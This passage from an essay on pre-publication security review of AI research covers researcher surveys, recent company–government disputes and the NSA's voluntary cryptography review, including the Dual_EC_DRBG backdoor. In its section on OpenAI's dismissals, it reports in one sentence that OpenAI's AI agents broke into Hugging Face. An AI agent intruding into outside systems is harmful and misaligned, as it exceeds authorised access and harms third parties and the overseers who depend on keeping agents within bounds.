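Some of the missing groups will be abroad, and a system used only by researchers in the United States would miss most of the field. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), only 25% of those who named the country where they worked chose the United States, while 11% chose Britain and 8% chose China. The questionnaire was in English, so these figures may understate the share working in China and other countries where researchers often publish in another language.

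Foreign researchers have good reasons to avoid a reviewer with ties to the American government. An author in Shanghai or Paris might expect the NSA to use an unpublished attack before anyone could fix the weakness. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also forbidden people to give details of undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher could not lawfully send a paper on such a flaw to a reviewer in Washington or Geneva. Reviewers in several countries could instead agree on common standards and each review local authors' papers, but they would have to trust one another to apply the standards honestly.

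### What authors have to trust

Whether authors trust a reviewer is too vague a question to answer unless it is split into questions about competence, good faith, restraint, confidentiality and equal treatment. Authors can check some of these more fully than others.

A panel's competence is the easiest quality to judge, because researchers can look at what its members have published and at the quality of the reasons they give. A reviewer who asks a group to remove a table that has already been public for six months in an earlier preprint will quickly lose that group's respect. A panel could also show its judgement by assessing a few old papers and publishing its reasoning for researchers who know the subject to check.

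Good faith means the reviewer wants to prevent harm and has no hidden purpose, such as helping an employer or collecting weaknesses to exploit. Nobody can observe a motive, but authors can find out who pays the reviewer and what happens to the information they hand over. For example, if a paper describes a flaw in a web browser, the reviewer could promise to tell the browser's maker within a week, and the maker could confirm that the reviewer did so. The NSA never fully overcame suspicion about its good faith in its earlier scheme for reviewing cryptography papers, and the scheme eventually lapsed.

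A competent and honest reviewer may still ask for too much. People whose job is to look for danger tend to find it, and they get blamed for clearing a harmful paper but not for delaying a useful one. If the mix of papers stays roughly the same, the share that receive a request is a reasonable test of restraint. The range of topics is another. A reviewer who starts with methods of attack and later asks authors to delay general improvements in training has gone beyond the original agreement, and a written list of topics would make that easy to see.

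Confidentiality is slow to demonstrate because authors notice it only when it fails. Suppose a reviewer has handled 50 papers without a leak. If the chance of a leak were 6% per paper, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time. The record therefore makes a leak rate well above 6% very unlikely, but it can't reliably distinguish a 1% rate from a 4% rate. A single leak could end the system in a week. Outside security audits and prompt deletion of papers provide some evidence sooner than a track record does.

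Authors also want assurance that the reviewer is no easier on a famous laboratory than on a doctoral student, and no harsher on foreigners or critics of the government. Statistics are of limited help. If the reviewer asks for a delay on three of ten company papers and five of ten university papers, the difference could easily be chance, or the university papers could have been more dangerous. Written reasons are better evidence when the panel is small. The reviewer could also hide authors' names from panel members, although specialists can often guess them.

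A reviewer may do well on some of these points and badly on others. Few researchers doubt that the NSA knows cryptanalysis and can keep a secret. Many would have more trust in the motives of a panel of university professors, but also more reason to worry about leaks.

### What surveys of researchers show

Most of the direct evidence on researchers' attitudes to review is old. In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, a team surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. About one in six of those invited responded, 524 in all. A clear majority thought that machine-learning institutions should conduct pre-publication reviews to assess potential harm, according to the results reported in 2021.

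That is encouraging, but the question was about what institutions should do. Someone who supports review in principle may still hope to skip it when a rival is close to publishing. The word "harm" also covers more than security risks, so a respondent could have had biased algorithms in mind.

The answers on trust suggest who should run a review. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They answered before language models came into wide use and before the disputes of 2026, so the ratings of particular companies are mainly of historical interest.

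In spring 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals at American companies about working for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38% of respondents felt positive about working on a project funded by the department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. The project's purpose made a large difference, with 86% willing to work on a hypothetical contract to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% for one to equip American soldiers with augmented-reality headsets.

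The most common reason people gave for refusing was fear of doing harm, followed by constraints on research, including limits on publishing. But relatively few respondents said looser publication rules would make them more willing to take part, while a majority said they would be more willing if the money went only to basic research. Researchers seem to care more about what the government will do with their work than about restrictions on publishing it. A government reviewer might therefore attract more researchers by credibly promising not to exploit the papers it reads than by promising fewer delays.

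A written promise may not be enough to persuade researchers to take part. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After receiving a link to the principles, more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness.

More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. If that pattern holds for security review, a company's staff could trust its review board while outsiders distrust it. Most respondents viewed the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology favourably, but ratings of the NSA were slightly unfavourable on average. A government that wanted researchers to submit papers might do better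 to put a civilian agency in charge and have the NSA advise it.

These findings come from 160 people, about 4% of those CSET invited, and some questions got answers from fewer than half of them. People with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply. CSET later compared its results with a 2021 RAND survey, which had 1,178 responses but a response rate of 1.1%. In both surveys, many technology workers were comfortable with military uses of AI, but their comfort depended heavily on the use. The agreement is reassuring, although two surveys with such low response rates could share the same bias.

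Newer surveys cover researchers' worries more than review. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues received 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had posted AI papers on arXiv. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 10.6% described malicious use, the most common answer, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.

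Researchers are therefore likely to be more receptive to a reviewer who talks about fraud and cyberattacks than to one who talks about extinction. Still, nearly nine in ten researchers gave some other answer, and 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also noted a sense among researchers that technological progress is inevitable. Researchers who believe someone else will publish a result anyway have little reason to delay publishing it themselves.

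Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. A university group might therefore refuse to show its paper to a panel of company employees. Some researchers would also object to an AI reviewer. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 56% of respondents opposed official AI-generated reviews of conference papers, although they might object less to a program that only decided which papers a person should read.

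### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Researchers at companies may want an outside opinion but be unsure whether they are allowed to ask for one. In early October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that they might have given some material to an outside AI safety organisation.

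OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers disputed this account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for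 putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

A letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups warned that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI" (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. If that happened here, enforcing the rule may help outside review, since companies will not give reviewers access if staff decide for themselves what to share. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for cooperating with a reviewer it had invited.

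Either way, other employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to an outside reviewer, and they do not know exactly what they are allowed to share. Some will presumably share less than the rules allow. A company that wanted its researchers to use an outside panel could tell them in writing what they may send, to whom and in what form. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes made while following that procedure.

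### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies have their own reasons to be wary, particularly when the government is the reviewer. Anthropic asked the Defense Department to promise not to use the Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

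In the resulting court case, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A military that depends on a supplier's software has an obvious interest in ensuring that the supplier cannot change or limit it during a conflict.

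Anthropic had more success in California, where a federal court found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, covers both rulings. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

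The dispute was about products, and nobody had asked Anthropic to withhold a paper. Even so, a company deciding whether to refuse a request from the NSA might wonder what else the Defense Department could do to it. Review is voluntary only if authors can refuse without being punished, and a government that is both reviewer and customer can punish a refusal without mentioning the paper. University groups have less to fear from losing product contracts, but many depend on federal grants.

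The dispute did not end Anthropic's cooperation with the government. VandeHei reported that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. Anthropic may have shared this because it trusted the agency with that problem, or because it thought keeping quiet would be worse.

Both disputes would be easier to contain if the reviewer had no power over the author's job or contracts. An independent panel could promise not to tell an employer or a government department that an author had rejected its advice. A government agency could make a similar promise, but authors would have to trust the rest of the government to honour it.

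### Whether review should be compulsory

The strongest argument for making review compulsory is that even a reviewer everyone trusted would miss papers whose authors never thought of submitting them. Governments require drug companies to have new medicines assessed because a company's bad decision would harm patients. The people a dangerous paper could harm have no more say than those patients, and a single careless group can undo the restraint of all the others.

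Making the review mandatory would also remove much of the disadvantage of taking part. If every group working on a problem had to wait two weeks, none would lose its place to a rival that had skipped the review, and no group would have to join first and wait for others to follow.

A legal duty would make it easier to check whether people complied. When the Trump administration asked frontier laboratories to pause some of their work on encryption, it was unclear whether all of them did, according to VandeHei. A law could require records and inspections and penalize false answers.

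Researchers might object less than one would expect. When CSET asked who should be responsible for reducing the harm from new AI technologies, nearly all of the 62 respondents included national governments, and they ranked individual researchers as the least responsible. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI experts in Pew's survey, like the public, wanted more regulation. Neither result shows support for compulsory review of papers, which would affect researchers much more directly than rules for companies' products.

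The main objection to compulsory review is that it would drive work elsewhere. In the example of the five groups, if three would consult a voluntary reviewer, there is a 36% chance that the result appears. A law that bound four of the five would lower the chance to 20%. But if one of those four moved abroad to escape the law, two groups would be outside the system and the chance would be 36% again. If two moved, it would be 49%, worse than under the voluntary system.

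Researchers could avoid a compulsory review by moving their work abroad, as some software developers did in the 1990s when American export rules restricted strong encryption. RSA Data Security, an American company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 that could sell encryption products outside those rules. Researchers who stayed could also avoid review by posting papers anonymously or by changing to a topic that the law did not cover. If the people who left were mainly those who find and fix weaknesses, the country would be less safe. Geller reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) that industry figures and independent experts have made a similar argument against the NSA's recent proposals.

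Compulsory review would still depend partly on trust. Reviewers need authors to explain what is new in a paper and what follow-up work they have planned. An author who resents the process can make a dangerous result sound routine, and a reviewer with hundreds of papers to read may not notice. US courts are also deeply suspicious of prior restraint (government orders that stop people from publishing), so a law that let officials block papers by private researchers would probably face a constitutional challenge.

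How easily researchers could leave a country depends on what their work requires. A frontier laboratory with thousands of staff and enormous data centres cannot move quickly, and there are few such laboratories to supervise. A mathematician who studies encryption may need only a laptop and an internet connection. Compulsory review is therefore more practical for research that requires the most capable unreleased models than for research that anyone can do at home. But as the models people can download become more capable, more of the research that once required unreleased models can be done at home.

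The law could also require authors in a few specified areas to show their papers to a reviewer and wait two weeks, but leave them free to publish regardless of the reviewer's advice. This would bring in careless authors without giving anyone the power to censor, and it would be easier to defend in court than a ban. Funders and employers could impose the same condition without a new law. The reviewer would then see many more of the dangerous papers, but would still have to persuade authors, including some who had never wanted a review, to follow the advice.

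## The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

Around 1980 the NSA considered asking Congress to make the review of cryptography papers compulsory, but it settled for a voluntary scheme. American cryptographers could send the agency their papers before publication and could ignore any changes it requested. They submitted hundreds of papers over the next few years, although the agency had recently been in dispute with some of the field's best-known researchers.

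### A new kind of cryptography

Until the 1970s, few people outside governments did serious research on codes. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. This was more practical for embassies than for banks with thousands of customers. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed a way around this problem. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message to a particular person, but only that person can decrypt it.

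In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a practical method of public-key encryption, now called RSA after their initials. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, such as 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, such as 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Someone who knows the two primes can calculate that the exponent 7 reverses this, because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4.

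An eavesdropper who could factor 33 into 3 and 11 could do the same calculation. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman proposed primes of about fifty digits, whose hundred-digit product nobody could then factor in a practical amount of time. Landau remarked in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that even schoolchildren factor numbers, yet the NSA was now paying for research on the subject.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives several reasons for the government's concern about open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not easily break, or learn that their existing codes were weak. Open research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which were hard to replace. Some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to stay in use until 2030.

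A reviewer of the voice-copying paper would worry about helping attackers. The NSA also worried about helping foreign governments protect messages it wanted to read. A better cipher for banks could count as a danger by that standard, so cryptographers had good reason to ask whose security a review would serve.

### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers shortly before its symposium at Cornell University, which included several papers on cryptography. He warned that the institute and its speakers might be prosecuted under arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* discovered he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee came to the same conclusion.

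The letter still frightened people. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) recounts that Stanford University's lawyers told a graduate student that the university would pay to defend a professor but might not pay to defend a student. The student's adviser presented the paper instead. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out the RSA paper. The symposium went ahead, the government took no action, and the MIT group resumed its mailings.

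In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Around the same time, inventors in Seattle received a similar order for the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler, and Reason's *Data Privacy* traces that order to the NSA too. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle one in October.

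The House Committee on Government Operations later sided with Davida. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), it called the order unjustified and refused to excuse it as "a well-meaning mid-level blunder". NSA director Bobby Inman testified that a board of senior employees now had to approve every request for a secrecy order, and that only seven of the agency's orders were still in force.

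The NSA also tried to influence who paid for research. In 1975, according to Pierce, it claimed that it alone could legally fund work on cryptology. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, found no basis for the claim. The NSF agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but said it would not accept objections without reasons.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it could not fund the cryptography part of his research for reasons of national security. Inman then telephoned him and offered NSA money. Landau saw a danger in this offer, because an agency that paid for the work might classify it. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December after all, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms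 in a grant for Rivest and negotiated different wording. MIT saw no need for the terms because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

Inman had meanwhile begun to argue the NSA's case in public. In a 1979 speech, he said that open publication was interfering with the agency's ability to gather and protect intelligence, and he called for a dialogue with academics. He also warned that the NSA might seek new legal powers if they could not agree, so researchers were under pressure when they negotiated a voluntary review.

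### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The NSF paid for it. The nine members included university administrators, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. Davida was also a member.

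The NSA proposed a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence. The law could have applied broadly, since it covered anything "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They had no security clearances and had not sought them, and the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the public members were not getting all the facts they needed. The group accepted the need for some restraint only as a working assumption. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they had a choice.

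In January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial. The NSA would consult professional societies and then announce which subjects it wanted to see papers on. Authors could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted and explain them "to the extent feasible".

An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. According to Landau, the committee's members would hold high-level security clearances, so they could examine secret evidence that the author could not see. The NSA could reject the committee's opinion, and following the NSA's own opinion was voluntary for authors and journals.

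The group gave authors a right of appeal and a partial promise of reasons. It asked only for a prompt answer, whereas the NSF's grant terms set a 60-day limit. But unlike NSF grantees, who had to wait for the answer, authors in the voluntary scheme could publish at any time.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and questioned whether the NSA's attempts to control publication were legal. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. In his view, weak encryption in banks and businesses endangered the country more than publication did. He advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

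Davida had personal reasons to distrust the NSA, but others shared his opinion. In July 1981 a panel of the NSF's own advisers called the scheme unnecessary, unprecedented and likely to damage American research. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) advised the government not to use export rules against scientific talks and papers. The experts they consulted disagreed sharply about what form any controls should take and how far people outside the military would comply voluntarily.

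Professional societies were cautious. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers but did not ask whether they had.

### What authors sent and what the NSA asked

Published accounts give these figures:

| Account | Papers submitted | What the NSA asked for |
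|---|---|---|
| Landau's first article | 35 | Minor changes to 2 |
| Wallerstein, 1982 | About 46 | Found security problems in 2, both resolved |
| Landau, January 1988 | More than 500 | Changes to "a small number" |
| NSA spokeswoman, August 1989 | Not given | Approved about 93% |
| National Research Council, 1996 | Not given | Only a few changes |

The scheme clearly grew. More than 450 papers arrived between Wallerstein's count in 1982 and the beginning of 1988, or roughly 80 a year.

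The number of requests is less clear. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that by 1988 the NSA would no longer give exact figures. If it approved 93% of 500 papers, it had some objection to about 35, a higher rate than the 2 in 46 of the early years. At least one researcher withheld a paper at the NSA's request.

These figures do not cover papers that authors never sent. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that some mathematicians refused to take part because they saw the arrangement as a threat to the free exchange of ideas, while others thought it workable. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control the research. Davida was still saying in 1989 that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

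Even so, the damage to research seems to have been small. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect. Landau thought that relations between the NSA and theoretical computer scientists had become fairly comfortable by 1988. She also noted that the agency benefited from the reviews, since it could learn what its competitors were doing by reading the papers they sent.

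The better relations helped in 1987, when the US government imposed a secrecy order on Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had invented a way for a smart card to prove its owner's identity without revealing the secret used to prove it. The US Army requested the order, apparently unaware that the inventors were foreigners who had already given talks on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. American computer scientists and a reporter from *The New York Times* telephoned the NSA, and the government rescinded the order within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help behind the scenes.

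The trial was supposed to last two years, but the scheme was still in effect in 1996. It later lapsed.

### Ralph Merkle's paper

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public-key cryptography as a student, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He had written a paper describing two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru for detecting whether anyone had altered a file. Most encryption needed special hardware to run quickly. Merkle designed his ciphers for ordinary computers, and one of them could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation.

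Xerox wanted a licence to export a program, so it showed the paper to the government. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and said it would prefer Xerox not to publish it, but an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review.

John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had obtained a copy of Merkle's paper from one of the colleagues Merkle had asked to comment on it. Gilmore (1989) wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if the paper appeared. Xerox's vice president for research said the company had made a business decision unrelated to pressure from the NSA.

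Gilmore posted the paper on Usenet, a computer network that reached more than 8,000 sites around the world. He also offered printed copies to anyone for $10, because export rules exempted information that the public could freely buy. He argued that no law let the government suppress the paper, since it was neither classified nor government-funded. Neither the government nor Xerox took him to court. Merkle, who had not asked him to release the paper, said he disagreed with Gilmore's actions.

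If Gilmore's account is right, Xerox was not really free to refuse its customer's request. But the case is an imperfect test of the voluntary scheme because the paper reached the government through an export application.

The case also shows how hard it is to withhold a paper that has already circulated. Xerox had been giving out copies for months without conditions, and a single reader who objected to the secrecy made the paper public. The release also helped defenders, because by 1991 Shamir and Eli Biham had published attacks on Khafre and Snefru that gave people reason not to rely on the weaker versions.

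### Whether the scheme failed

Pierce wrote in 1984 that the voluntary system had failed and that many researchers disliked it. He quoted James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, which said that the people the system was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. Pierce wanted Congress to replace the voluntary system and the export rules with limited compulsory review.

Wallerstein, writing for the National Academies two years earlier, described a system that was working reasonably well. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the 46 submissions arrived over about two years, the NSA saw roughly a quarter of the field's output or more. Participation was far from universal, but authors were not ignoring the scheme. The later total of 500 makes Pierce's description look even less accurate.

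Pierce's argument about coverage was stronger. The NSA wanted to see every relevant paper, and a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that. Wallerstein reported that the NSA worried about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might reach the public before the agency could object. Authors could send a paper to the NSA and a journal on the same day, so colleagues might read it before the agency did. RSA had spread in much the same way when *Scientific American* described the method in August 1977, months before the formal paper appeared.

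The two authors measured different things. The scheme got many researchers to cooperate with little disruption to their work, but it could not reliably stop the rare paper that the NSA feared most. It is also unclear how much harm the scheme prevented, since nobody outside the agency could examine the changes it requested or tell whether foreign governments found the same results on their own.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the NSA understood their work as well as anyone. Problem papers were also rare. ArXiv now receives more computer science papers in a day than those cryptographers published in a year, and no agency has expertise in all the subjects they cover.

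### The law behind the request

The NSA needed researchers to cooperate partly because its legal powers were weaker than Meyer's letter suggested. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the government license exports of weapons, and the regulations under it treated cryptographic devices and technical information about them as munitions. Mailing a paper abroad could count as an export. Wilful violations carried up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeals court observed in 1978 that the definition of technical information was so broad that it could cover the basic principles of the diesel engine, because military trucks use diesel engines.

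Officials sometimes used these rules against scientists. In August 1982 they forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego by threatening to enforce the rules. But the Justice Department had concluded in a 1978 internal memorandum that the rules were unconstitutional when they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum did not bind other agencies, but the Study Group knew about it, which must have weakened the NSA's argument for compulsory review.

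The constitutional problem is prior restraint, which courts allow under the First Amendment only in exceptional circumstances. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used public sources. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

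Export rules had other weaknesses as a form of censorship. In a speech to the National Research Council, Shari Steele (1995) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the standards for granting a licence were too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions. Pierce had criticised the rules in 1984 for not requiring a court to review each refusal.

The government relaxed the rules before the Supreme Court could rule on them. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the remaining restrictions were an unconstitutional prior restraint, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and in 2000 the government loosened the rules again. That year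 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

Export rules now generally exempt published research. They also exempt fundamental research before it is published, but only if the researchers remain free to publish it. An author who agrees in a voluntary review to keep a result secret for security reasons may therefore lose the exemption while the agreement lasts, and might then need a licence to discuss the work with a foreign colleague.

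The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the government used against Davida, is still in force. The Patent Office must impose a secrecy order when a defence agency tells it that disclosing an invention would harm national security. At the end of 1958, 6,149 orders were in force, and there were around 6,000 again in the early 2020s. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and inventors rarely obtained compensation. The law gives the government no power over a researcher who publishes a paper without applying for a patent, so most people who write AI papers could avoid it.

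Officials can also classify only information that the government produces, owns or controls, which usually excludes a private researcher's work done without government funding. But the government can impose conditions by contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

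The main protection for federally funded science is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It followed a 1982 National Academies study, which concluded that relying on secrecy would slow American science and ultimately weaken national security. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It says that such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control.

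NSDD-189 remains in effect, and officials reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010, but it has significant gaps. It makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has written into law, and a president could revoke it without congressional approval. It has little about research that companies fund themselves, which now includes much of the work on frontier AI models. It also doesn't stop an agency from asking an author to delay publication.

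### The NSA's reputation after the Study Group

Cryptographers were already suspicious of the NSA before the Study Group met because of its part in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and recommended to business. The cipher came from IBM, and the NSA had recommended changes to it. Its key was 56 bits long instead of the original 128, which made it much easier to break by trying every key. Nobody would explain how the designers had chosen certain tables inside the cipher, and some people suspected a hidden weakness.

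In 1990 Biham and Shamir described differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that was new to most academics. The National Research Council noted that some of the NSA's changes to the Data Encryption Standard appeared to have strengthened it against this attack. Although the shorter key was a real weakness, the agency had improved the cipher's tables and could not take credit for it.

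The Clipper chip damaged the NSA's reputation again. The White House announced the chip, which encrypted telephone calls, in 1993. It used a secret NSA cipher and kept a copy of each key so that police and intelligence agencies could listen in with legal authority. Almost everyone who sent written comments on the proposed standard opposed it, but the government adopted it.

A random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG did more lasting harm. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had designed and promoted the generator, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in 2006.

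The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. It also keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs all but 16 bits of the first coordinate of *sQ*, meaning *Q* added to itself *s* times, and uses the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Working out *s* from *sQ* is practically impossible, but someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* does not need *s*. That person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover *sQ* and multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, which gives the next secret number and every output after it.

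Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007. The NSA had supplied *P* and *Q* without showing how it chose them, though Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the agency of knowing *d*. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, using documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and linked this effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

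That December, Reuters reported that RSA Security, the company founded by the inventors of RSA, had made the generator the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. The company denied knowingly weakening its products. The NSA has never admitted to a backdoor. In 2015 its director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote only that the agency's failure to stop supporting the generator after 2007 was "regrettable".

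NIST's outside advisers told the institute to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, according to AFCEA's *Cryptography Advisory Group Addresses NIST Ties to NSA*. The affair also gave authors more reason to suspect that the NSA would exploit weaknesses it found in their papers.

After 2013, people looked harder at the NSA's other contributions, including the elliptic curves in a US standard for digital signatures adopted in 2000. The NSA had supplied long numbers called seeds, and a public formula turned each seed into a curve. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but the origin of the seeds was unknown. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve. No one found such a weakness, but the possibility worried some cryptographers.

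Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) that an unreleased Claude model had worked out the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

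The discovery makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, because generating seeds from a clock leaves far less room to search for a convenient one. It does not clear the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency could have avoided about 25 years of suspicion by recording how it made the seeds and publishing the method with the standard. Instead, the explanation came in the same year that the NSA was asking AI companies to trust its judgement about encryption research.

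## Review through journals in nuclear physics and the life sciences

American physicists set up a voluntary review system, with no government agency in charge, forty years before cryptographers began sending their papers to the NSA. They relied on journal editors, who saw most important physics papers before publication. Editors in the life sciences later took on a similar job, but they had many more papers to handle, and there was much less agreement about the danger.

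### Leo Szilard's attempt to stop publication

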